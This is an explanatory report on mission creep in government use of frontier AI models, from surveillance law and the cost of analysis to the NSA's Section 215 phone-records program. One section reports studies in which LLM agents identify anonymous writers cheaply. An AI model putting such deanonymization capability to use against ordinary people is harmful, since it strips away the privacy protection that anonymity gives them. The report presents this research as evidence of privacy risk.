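# Mission creep in government use of frontier AI, and the safeguards that limit it

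## What mission creep means and how agencies are authorized to act

Mission creep is the gradual expansion of the use of a power, dataset or tool beyond its approved purpose, without a new, open decision to allow the wider use. American newspapers began using the phrase in 1993 about the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Somalia, and writers have since applied it to many other fields, including government surveillance. It typically starts with something modest, such as a database of offenders, a power to intercept foreign spies or a network of traffic cameras. Years later, officials use it for other purposes or on other people, and nobody can say when that was approved.

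Mission creep is an old problem, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, makes it easier. Unlike a fingerprint scanner, which does one job, a frontier model can read, summarize, infer and act across many tasks. An agency that buys one for a single task already has the means to do hundreds of others, and an employee only has to type a different instruction to put it to a new use. Whether that use is mission creep depends on what the agency had permission to do and who could have authorized it to do more.

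### From function creep to mission creep

Scholars have mostly studied mission creep under the name "function creep". Britain's Human Genetics Commission treated the two terms as synonyms in *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009), a report on the national police DNA database. Early definitions were loose enough to cover a library catalogue that starts to list films. In *It all happened so slowly*, an article on Norway's DNA database, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) defined function creep as any change in the use of a technology, especially an added use. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch article, included two processes: people add new functions to a system built for something else, or they link systems and data that had served separate functions.

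Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had examined the concept. He defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which depends on norms rather than engineering. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind, and "imperceptibly" means that it looked like more of the same while it was happening. The change is contestable because people had no occasion to argue about it at the time.

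"Imperceptible" is hard to check, though, because it doesn't specify who fails to notice the expansion. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) paraphrases Koops's idea as expansion "without an explicit decision". The paraphrase is narrower than the original and more useful for judging governments, because an explicit decision leaves a record that someone can produce, such as a vote, an order or a signed memorandum.

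That test separates mission creep from several things that resemble it, such as abuse by an individual. A police officer who looks up a former partner in a criminal database knowingly breaks a rule and hides it, and the remedy is discipline. Mission creep is institutional. Supervisors know about the new use, colleagues do the same, and a lawyer can often find a reading of the rules that permits it, so there may be nobody to discipline.

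An expansion that a legislature openly approves does not count as creep under the stricter definition, because legislators make the choice in public and voters can hold them accountable for it. Prescription-monitoring databases in the United States, for example, began as a tool for prescribers. State laws then explicitly opened them to the police, and in many places they now serve criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* calls this function creep, though it does not meet the stricter definition. A patient whose records end up with a detective may be no better off because legislators approved it, but the complaint is then about a bad law, and the remedy is to change the law.

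Not every new method counts as mission creep, either. An agency that replaces a paper index with a search engine, or hires translators for a language its targets have begun to speak, is making an ordinary adaptation, because its purpose, the people affected and the group of users stay roughly the same. Surveillance is also not mission creep if it was the original purpose of a system. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) points out that governments have in some cases intended an identity system for surveillance from the beginning.

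Safeguard rollbacks are harder to classify. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) uses the term for cases where the purpose of a surveillance power stays much the same but the protections around it weaken, usually after someone has argued that they make the power ineffective. The paper distinguishes rollbacks from creep. In this report, whether a rollback counts as mission creep depends on who weakened the protections. Approval normally covers conditions as well as purposes, so an agency that quietly stops observing a condition has gone beyond its approval, unless a parliament has repealed that condition.

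### Four kinds of expansion

The police built up the British DNA database to identify offenders. It underwent, or nearly underwent, every kind of expansion that matters here, and the Human Genetics Commission recorded them.

The database acquired a new purpose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Asian tsunami of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005, when the law was relaxed so that the police could search it to identify the dead. It also began to include volunteers who feared so-called honour-based violence and wanted the police to be able to identify them as victims. The Human Genetics Commission thought this had a real benefit but was a significant step, because if enough people joined for such reasons, a criminal investigation database would become a general register of biometric identity.

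Another worry was that new agencies would gain access. A European decision on police data made an entry in any member state's forensic database potentially available to every police force in the Union. The Commission had significant concerns, above all about the exchange of information on British citizens with no convictions. It also objected that Britain had accepted the decision without adequate consultation or a law for Parliament to debate.

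The last kind draws a new inference from data already held, without new data or a new user. Relatives share DNA, so a partial match between a crime-scene sample and a stored profile can suggest that the culprit is a relative of the person on file. This technique, which police call familial searching, reaches people whom the police never put in the database. The Commission noted that, unless the searches are also restricted, one can then no longer claim that the database covers only a defined category of person.

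Inference is the kind of mission creep that frontier AI affects most directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argues that capable models applied to large government data holdings could change the practical boundaries of surveillance, even if the agency obtained each dataset legally. Rules on collection do not cover such inference because it requires no new collection, and a log of who opened which file may not reveal it.

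### The layers of authorization

A use is authorized if it falls within the statute, court order, policy or contract under which an agency holds a power or tool. In the United States, these permissions form a hierarchy under the Constitution, and different people control each level.

| Layer | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Outer limits, such as the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches | Congress and the states, by amendment, which is rare; judges, by interpretation |
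| Statute | Which powers an agency has, and on what conditions | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto; a sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it |
| Court order | Whether a particular search, or a program of surveillance, may go ahead | The court that issued it, or a higher court |
| Executive policy | How officials use the powers they have | The president, the attorney general or the head of an agency, sometimes in secret |
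| Contract | The terms on which a company supplies a tool | The agency and the company, by agreement |

Generally, a lower layer can narrow but not widen what a higher one allows, so a contract can prohibit uses that the law permits. This was the issue when the AI company Anthropic refused to let its model be used for mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the model for essentially any lawful purpose.

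The layers of authorization also expire separately. Section 702, the 2008 law that let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12, 2026. According to lawmakers and congressional aides cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a court had approved another year of surveillance in March. That approval outlasted the statute and kept the program running. Six days before the lapse, two senior senators had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

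In an ordinary criminal case, police generally need a warrant to read someone's messages. A warrant is a judge's prior permission for a particular search. The judge grants it on probable cause, which roughly means a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

Foreign intelligence has its own procedure under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. The act created the FISA Court, which hears the government's applications mostly in secret and without an opposing party. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using the line or place to be monitored. Section 702 removed the need for individual orders when the targets were foreigners abroad. The court instead reviewed general procedures that covered up to a year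 at a time.

When an agency targets a foreigner, it may also gather messages from Americans in contact with that person. This is called incidental collection. American law gives extra protection to a "US person", chiefly a citizen or lawful permanent resident. Minimization rules determine how long the agency keeps the messages, who may see them and when it must hide names. An analyst can search the stored messages, for example by name or e-mail address, and each search is called a query. Querying is a separate act from collection, and permission to collect the messages does not determine which queries are allowed.

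### An invented example

Suppose a foreign-intelligence agency licenses a frontier model. The contract and an internal policy permit the agency to use the model only to translate the messages of foreign targets abroad into English for its own analysts. Over three years, the use changes in five steps.

1. The agency adds four dialects and moves to a newer version of the model. Purpose, people and users stay as they were. This is legitimate adaptation, and a demand for fresh approval would waste everyone's time.

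2. Analysts who have fallen behind tell the model to summarize each conversation and rank it by urgency. Reasonable people differ on this one. A human translator would also have said "read this first", and the aim is still to understand foreign messages. On the other hand, the approval covered translation, and the model's ranking now determines which messages a person ever reads. A short written decision by the agency's management would settle the doubt cheaply.

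3. A team searches the stored messages for Americans who wrote to the targets, and has the model set out what each of them said. The agency collected these messages incidentally. Now the Americans are the subject of the search, which makes them a new group of targets. Statute and court-approved procedures may well allow some queries of this sort, but the license to translate does not.

4. The team asks the model which of those Americans seem to be in debt, estranged from their families or sympathetic to a foreign government. No message contains the answer. The model infers it from hundreds of them, and the agency has gained a new inference from data it already held.

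5. A federal police agency receives an account and uses the system in drug cases. Here a new agency and a new purpose arrive together. A change of this size calls for a decision by Congress, or at least by officials who answer to it and tell it what they have done. In the example, two office heads arranged it by e-mail.

The people involved may all have acted in good faith. Each was clearing a backlog or helping a colleague, and each step went only a little further than the last. Only someone who compares the fifth use with the original approval sees how far the agency has moved, which is what Koops meant by an imperceptible transformation. If Congress had debated the drug cases and voted to allow them, the fifth step would be an authorized use, wise or unwise, rather than mission creep. It would be abuse if a single analyst had run a neighbor's messages through the model out of curiosity.

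### Whether the word prejudges the matter

Officials can fairly object that "creep" is a pejorative word and that governments have to adapt. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the word's connotations, and in the preprint of his article he asked why authors write "function creep" and not "innovation". The people who draft a statute cannot foresee a tsunami or a new kind of fraud, and an agency that leaves lawful information unused because nobody thought of the use in advance may fail the people it is there to protect. Even the Human Genetics Commission, which did not favour unlimited police databases, wrote that function creep is often beneficial and has brought real progress in many fields.

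Under this definition, expansion is not mission creep if it was decided on by an accountable person or body with authority at the right layer, who understood what was changing and had to answer for it. Having to ask for approval can change the outcome. In 2009 the British government proposed a bill that would have let a minister order data sharing between databases, including the DNA database. The Information Commissioner, the country's data-protection regulator, called the provisions too wide and their safeguards relatively weak, and the justice secretary, Jack Straw, announced that he would seek to withdraw them. Asking had earlier led to approval for another use of the DNA database, when the law allowed it to be used to identify disaster victims.

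*Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (Ameen, Towfiq and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a court could apply when a city reuses civic data for security. The judge would establish the original purpose and its legal basis, then whether the new purpose is materially different, and then whether it is explicitly authorized. The judge would also consider limits on sharing and retention, risks to rights, and independent oversight. The test is not settled law, but its order is sensible because the court would ask who allowed the new use before considering its merits.

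Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that people who treat mission creep as an exception misunderstand algorithmic systems, which their makers build to be repurposed. Whoever defines a system's "purpose" also decides what counts as a departure from it, and the mandates of police and intelligence agencies are broad enough to cover almost anything. For example, British law allowed the DNA database to be used for "purposes related to the prevention or detection of crime", and the Human Genetics Commission remarked that this wording could cover a very large number of functions. The Commission named two safeguards, a precise definition of the database's proper function and effective regulation of its use, and considered the regulation useless without the definition.

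Kornweitz's point limits the accountability test. If the original approval is for "national security", no later use will need a new decision, and the test will find no creep however much the use changes. With older tools, the equipment itself partly limited how an agency could use a broad approval, because a wiretap could only tap a wire. A frontier model has no such built-in function, so its proper use depends on what the people who approved it wrote down.

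## The argument that cheaper analysis leads agencies to expand their uses

Critics of government surveillance often argue from its price. If following a suspect takes a team of agents several weeks, a police force saves the method for serious cases. If software can do comparable work for a few dollars, the force no longer has to choose. The argument has four premises:

1. A general-purpose model makes each further use cheap.
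2. Many limits on surveillance were practical. They rested on the cost of human labor, with no law behind them.
3. Agencies gain from results and seldom pay for overreach.
4. People outside an agency learn of new uses late.

If all four hold, agencies will keep adding uses unless something makes those uses more expensive or more visible. Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at the American digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, made the core of this argument to a House subcommittee in June. He testified that before smartphones, many protections relied on the high cost of surveillance, because tracking any one person took a lot of work.

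### What a further use costs

An agency's first use of a model can be expensive because engineers have to connect the model to the agency's data and security staff have to approve the system. A second use on the same data needs little of that work. The agency pays for the time someone spends writing the new instruction, and it pays the supplier a charge that depends on the amount of text processed.

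Suppose an agency already holds one million messages and wants to know which mention a planned journey. Assume each message has 150 words, or 200 tokens, and an analyst needs one minute to read it and record an answer. The model receives 100 tokens of instructions with each message and returns 50. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 33-3021.06* lists an intelligence analyst's median pay as $45.09 an hour, using wage data for detectives and criminal investigators. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, plus 10% for processing only in the United States. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model GPT-6 Luna, plus 10% on the service that meets the federal cloud-security standard.

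| Who reads the million messages | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 16,667 hours at $45.09 | $751,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 300 million tokens in, 50 million out, plus 10% | $4,840 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning at length | The same, but 500 million tokens out | $24,640 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 300 million tokens in, 50 million out, plus 10% | $60.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, then analysts | Model as above; analysts spend five minutes on each of 10,000 flagged messages | $42,415 |

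On these assumptions, the analysts cost about 155 times as much as the stronger model. The ratio falls to 26 if the analysts skim each message in ten seconds, which brings their cost down to $125,250. It falls to about 30 if they read at the original speed but the model reasons at length. These figures leave out collection, secure hardware and the analysts' benefits. The comparison also overstates the savings from using the model, because no agency planned to have people read every message. Analysts used keyword searches, which cost almost nothing but can't find a journey that the writer only hints at.

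In the last row, human checking accounts for almost nine-tenths of the cost. An agency that wants to save money on such a system will therefore look first at reducing the checking.

The low price also removes a point at which a project would need approval. A project that needs eight analysts for a year has to go into a budget request, where a manager or a legislative committee may ask what it is for. An office can probably spend $4,840 without asking anyone. This makes mission creep easier, though it doesn't make a use unauthorized.

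### Protection that rested on cost

The best figures on the old practical limits come from location tracking. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered police use of a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team and several vehicles. Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) does.

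They assumed that federal agents, at $50 an hour, would follow a vehicle covertly and without a break. They counted wages, fuel and service fees but not the cost of buying equipment.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 |
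| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| One car with a device that imitates a cell tower | $105 | $105 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The beeper saves some labor, but two agents still have to drive behind the suspect. With the GPS device, agents only have to install and remove it, so its cost advantage grows with time. Using five cars costs about 28 times as much as the GPS device over one day and 770 times as much over 28 days ($184,800 against $240). In a blog post quoted in IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*, Soltani concluded that low costs had "essentially eliminated" the implicit protection.

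The legal scholar Harry Surden calls a barrier of cost or difficulty a "structural" right, because it protects people much as a legal right would until a new technology removes it. Bankston and Soltani adopted the term and proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of the old one. They conceded that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, and they confined their essay to location tracking, though they hoped the approach would be useful elsewhere. Machine reading would meet that threshold in every row of the calculation above, including the row in which analysts check the results. Some judges have objected that this reasoning equates police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Bankston and Soltani answered that they welcomed efficiency and opposed only radical increases in power without new legal constraints.

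Their estimates also exclude the cost of reviewing what the trackers record, which in 2014 was still a large protection because somebody had to look at the data. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, draws on his reporting on the documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence, in 2013. He recalls that the agency's ambition to "collect it all" exceeded its capacity to analyze the material. He adds that London is similar, with cameras everywhere and nobody watching what they record. Frontier models lower the cost of this review.

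The need for human labor also limited surveillance because the workers had to cooperate. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who was giving his own opinions, points out that East Germany needed about one percent of its population as informants, in addition to its full-time secret police. He argues that an army of AI agents would not leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order. But East Germany wanted mass surveillance badly enough to recruit all those people, so the need for labor mainly restrained states that had other reasons for restraint.

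### Finding the person behind the text

Anonymity is another protection that depended largely on how much work it took to identify someone. A skilled investigator could often work out who had written a set of unsigned posts, but seldom had a reason to spend hours doing it. Several studies in 2026 measured how much language models have reduced that work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the names and links, gave the agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%). When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time, and each attempt cost $1 to $4. In a separate test, the researchers looked for the forum accounts of 987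 LinkedIn members among about 89,000 candidates. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, models found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

The models matched far more users when given more text. In a test on Reddit film discussions, with the threshold set so that 90% of matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their data and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An intelligence agency with years of someone's messages is closer to the second case.

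Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that those Hacker News users were easier to find than most people, because they had linked their forum accounts to public profiles and so weren't hiding their identities. The researchers also tried partly redacted transcripts of real interviews that Anthropic had published, and identified nine of 33 scientists, with two wrong names. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier identified six of 24 from the same collection. No one could check either set of matches against a list of true names.

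Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, got around this by writing 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They tested 15 configurations of current models. The five strongest identified 47% to 48% of the subjects, and high-confidence identifications from the six best search-enabled configurations were correct 89% to 97% of the time. When names and places were masked in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had already identified, at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them, which matters for rules that protect people by hiding their names.

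Wen and Li also went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The high success rates come from people with a substantial public presence, and nobody has shown that a model can name an ordinary person from one conversation. But a government has tax, travel and phone records that the researchers lacked. Lermen and colleagues say that what has changed is the cost, since the models use the same clues that a good investigator would recognize. That supports the premise about practical limits rather directly.

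### Whether the courts restore the balance

Cheaper analysis need not lead to wider surveillance if judges add a legal protection whenever a practical one disappears. The law professor Orin Kerr argues that American courts have done roughly this for generations. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Each later invention disturbs the balance between them. In Kerr's account, the Supreme Court tries to restore that balance by tightening Fourth Amendment protection when a tool gives the police much more power and loosening it when a tool helps criminals.

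The theory explains some rules that seem odd. Police need a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house, because the imager is a new tool that lets them sense what is happening behind the walls, but they can search a car without one, because cars gave criminals a new means of escape. The theory also gives agencies a respectable argument for flexibility. If suspects use AI to write in many languages or to hide a plan among thousands of messages, cheap machine reading may only restore the ability police had before.

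Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, replied in *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011) that the theory doesn't easily explain many of the Court's cases or help with the hardest ones. Kerr answered in part, in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, that judges can use any point before the new technology as their baseline and need not go back to 1791. His position grew stronger when the Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone in *Riley* (2014) and to obtain long-term phone-location records in *Carpenter* (2018). Kerr cites both cases in Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* as proof that the Court has adopted equilibrium-adjustment as its method.

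Even on Kerr's account, the adjustment comes late, and he thinks it should. He advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology, its use and its social effects have stabilized, because judges who rule earlier are likely to get it wrong. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how long that can take. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 meters of the building around that time. Seven years later, in June 2026, the Court held 6–3 that acquiring such data is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Crocker and Lynch (2026) emphasized in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* that the ruling covers even short-term tracking. Macdonald (2026) noted in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the ruling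 does not ban police access.

*Chatrie* is good evidence that courts adjust, but it gives little reason to expect them to do so in time for frontier AI, which may change substantially in seven years. The holding also concerns the acquisition of data and leaves open whether judges will treat an inference from data already held as a search.

### Rewards, penalties and late discovery

The premise about incentives has been measured less, but *Chatrie* itself provides some evidence for it. The federal trial judge found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, yet let prosecutors use the evidence under an exception for officers who act in good faith. The exception has a sensible basis, since these officers had first obtained a magistrate's approval, but it let the police keep the benefit of a search that the judge considered unconstitutional.

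Rewards for results seem to explain this expansion less well. Ball recalls that when Congress asked the NSA for successes from the mass collection that Snowden had exposed, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group, after spending billions of dollars. Fear of blame after an attack seems a better explanation, and it also encourages agencies to expand, since no one investigates them for properly leaving a message unread. Programs can shrink too, as the NSA's did when it eventually abandoned its collection of Americans' phone records.

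There is also pressure to move fast with AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Defense Department strategy documents call for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles to testing and deployment. Guariglia attributes the hurry partly to national interest and partly to lobbying by companies.

The record of secret programs is more persuasive evidence that overreach is discovered late. Barak observes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden. Guariglia expects AI to make this problem worse, because suppliers' trade secrets add to government secrecy, and neither plaintiffs nor independent auditors can examine how a system reached its conclusions. A person who is flagged by a model but never charged has no trial at which to learn about the flag.

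But the public sometimes learns of a disputed use early. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over lawful uses became public while it was still going on, before anyone had shown that the disputed surveillance had taken place. Barak adds that AI can scale oversight as well as surveillance. An inspector could have a model read a million entries in an agency's search log for the same few thousand dollars as in the calculation above. The inspector would still need access to the log, which cheaper analysis doesn't provide.

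### What slows expansion down

Bureaucratic delays can slow the expansion this argument predicts, but they apply mostly to the purchase of a tool. Procurement takes years, lawyers review new systems, and many pilot projects never leave the pilot stage. In March 2026 Barak described OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon as one under which the company would deploy its models gradually, beginning with the least risky areas, and would not for the time being work with the department's intelligence agencies. Such delays protect people whether or not anybody designed them to. Once a general-purpose model is running on an agency's network, however, a new use may need no purchase, and the legal office will review it only if somebody submits it.

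Unreliable output is a more serious obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists calls frontier systems probabilistic and brittle, particularly when an adversary is trying to fool them. When targets are rare, even a small error rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose that 100 of the million messages matter, and that a model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 messages, and more than 99% of the flags will be false. If analysts have to check them all, the time this takes limits what the agency can do. Guariglia worries that officials short of time will instead rubber-stamp whatever the system produces. The errors would then fall on the people flagged, so unreliability slows expansion only where someone makes the agency check.

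Defenders of the agencies also point out that voters may want the new use. Guariglia himself grants that the ability to combine scattered data would be strategically valuable in many cases. When analysis gets cheaper, a legislature has an excellent reason to reconsider what government should do. The four premises imply that expansion will happen whether or not anyone approves it, but not that it is bad. Public silence afterwards is hard to read as approval. Ball writes that after some initial outrage the world largely shrugged at Snowden's revelations. Some people may have been content, and others may have thought objecting was useless.

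### Restraint leaves no scandal

The historical evidence for the argument suffers from selection bias. Researchers learn about surveillance from leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, all of which begin with something that went wrong. When an agency's lawyer rejects a proposed search, or an analyst decides not to ask for one, the only record is at most a memo in a file. The known cases will therefore include many expansions and few refusals, even if refusals were far more common. Collecting more of these cases won't show how often agencies expand their uses.

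Secrecy biases the record the other way, because some expansions never come to light, and these probably include a disproportionate share of the ones agencies had the most reason to hide. Nobody knows which error is larger, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

If an agency logged every new use that its staff proposed for a model, including those it turned down, an inspector could calculate the share approved and see whether it rose as prices fell. Audits of randomly chosen searches would also help, because they would cover ordinary work as well as disasters. Lower costs explain why expansion has become easier, but without such records its frequency remains unknown.

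## Secret legal interpretations that widened surveillance powers

A surveillance power can also grow without new technology if an agency's lawyers interpret an existing law more broadly. Such interpretation is ordinary when it is public, because statutes use words such as "relevant" and "necessary" that somebody has to apply to situations the drafters did not foresee. People who object to an interpretation can challenge it in court or ask the legislature to rewrite the law, but they won't know to do so if the interpretation is secret.

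The best-documented case is the NSA's collection of American telephone records under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law Congress passed after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The fullest public account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch.

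### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Before 2001, the FBI could ask the FISA Court for the records of only four kinds of business, such as telephone carriers and car-rental firms. It had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement for facts about a person. In March 2006 Congress tightened the power slightly by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

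While Congress was debating such limits, executive-branch lawyers were preparing to use the same section for a program that already existed. Since late 2001 the NSA had collected telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the FISA Court to approve the collection under Section 215. Its argument had three steps:

1. Terrorists' calls are somewhere among the billions that pass through the United States, but investigators don't know which calls they are.
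2. The NSA can trace a suspect's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, only if it has already stored the records in bulk.
3. All the records are therefore relevant, although most of them have nothing to do with terrorism.

The government's lawyers did not mention several difficulties. Section 215 allowed the FBI, but not the NSA, to obtain records. It did not clearly allow a court to demand records that a company had not yet created. A separate privacy statute barred telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a Section 215 order. The government did not raise this last point with the court until late 2008.

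On May 24, 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order, without an opinion explaining why. Telephone companies had to send the NSA new records every day, and the court renewed the order about every 90 days. The records contained the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

Analysts could start a search only from a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow contacts three steps out. If each number had been in touch with 100 new ones, a single search would reach about a million numbers. The court's orders covered nearly all the records of certain companies, but the NSA may have received far less than the whole country's. The government did not publish a total, but EPIC's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, a case page by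 a privacy group, cites reports from around 2014 that the agency was collecting only about 30% of phone records.

### A second secret reading

For more than two years, the NSA violated the program's main protection, the suspicion test, every day. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned of an automated "alert list", which compared incoming records with nearly 18,000 numbers of interest to analysts. Fewer than 2,000 of them had passed the test. The government told the court that the NSA had understood the restrictions to apply only to "archived data", not to records that had yet to enter the archive.

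Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity", since it would make compliance with the test optional. The NSA had privately interpreted a secret order, which itself rested on a secret interpretation of the statute, so only people with access to the classified material could have objected.

Analysts also made improper searches by hand. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records without realizing it. The government itself reported these violations to the court, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

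Walton let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly described it as vital to national security. In March 2009 he required the court's approval for each number analysts wanted to search. Six months later he let the NSA approve searches itself again, under more detailed rules.

### The argument over legality

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* revealed the program, using documents from Snowden. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first explained its approval in an opinion that August, *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), more than seven years after its first order. At the hearing, Justice Department lawyers argued for the program, FBI and NSA staff testified, and nobody argued against it. Judge Claire Eagan accepted that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA's method of analysis needed it.

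A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected this reasoning as circular in January 2014. The government had built a tool that worked by collecting everything, then argued that everything was relevant because the tool required it. The board wrote that, on this view, relevance was "limited only by the government's technological capacity to ingest information" and sift it. Terrorists also open bank accounts, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, so the same argument would cover everyone's records of those activities.

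This objection matters more as analysis gets easier. If records count as relevant because a search tool needs them, an agency's legal power grows whenever its tools improve, without a vote by legislators. For example, once a frontier model could usefully search every hotel booking, an agency could argue that the law lets it collect them all.

The government also made a stronger argument that wasn't circular, comparing the program to civil lawsuits and grand-jury investigations. In those cases, courts sometimes allow demands for large bodies of documents when nobody can pick out the useful ones in advance. The board agreed that this was the right comparison, but concluded that none of the cases supported collection of this kind. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the finding that the program was unlawful.

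Federal judges also disagreed about the program. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper* records that Judge William Pauley upheld it in New York in December 2013, 11 days after Judge Richard Leon had ruled against it in Washington. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) appealed Pauley's decision.

On May 7, 2015, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone data. The court did not decide whether the program was constitutional. *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the judges' objection that the records might prove useful only "at some unknown time in the future".

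### What the records achieved

In 2013 the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved Section 215. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, examined those 12 and sorted them by what the telephone records had contributed. Some cases fall into more than one category.

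| Contribution of the telephone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
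| Directly contributed to disrupting an attack | 0 |

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by monitoring the e-mail of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later provided one accomplice's number, but the FBI already knew about him. The only suspect the records arguably helped to identify was Basaaly Moalin, who had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations.

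The board acknowledged that a tool can be useful without ever supplying the decisive clue. Bulk records can also reveal links that targeted requests miss. Suppose suspect A calls B, whose number looks unremarkable, and B often calls suspect C. An investigator who has only A's records may never request B's and so miss the link to C. But in the cases the agencies themselves had chosen, the board found little sign that bulk records had produced results that targeted requests could not have.

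### The government's defense

Officials defended the program by pointing out, correctly, that judges had approved it, congressional committees knew about it and the threat was grave. FISA Court judges renewed the program for years, and the intelligence and judiciary committees received the first application and order before Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The board accepted that the terrorist threat was real and that officials had acted in good faith.

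Judicial approval was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Former FISA Court judges told the board that they were comfortable hearing only from the government about individual targets, but that opposing views would have greatly improved their decisions on requests for whole new programs. Until 2009, the judges had also renewed the program based on inaccurate descriptions of how it worked.

Most members of Congress knew much less than the committees. The executive branch prepared a briefing paper of about five pages, which contained no legal analysis, and encouraged the intelligence committees to share it. Members could read it only in a secure room and could not copy it or take their notes away. Before the 2011 vote, the House intelligence committee did not share the paper with the rest of the House. The government later argued that Congress had adopted the secret interpretation by extending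 the law. In the board's view, that would mean members had endorsed an interpretation many of them could not read.

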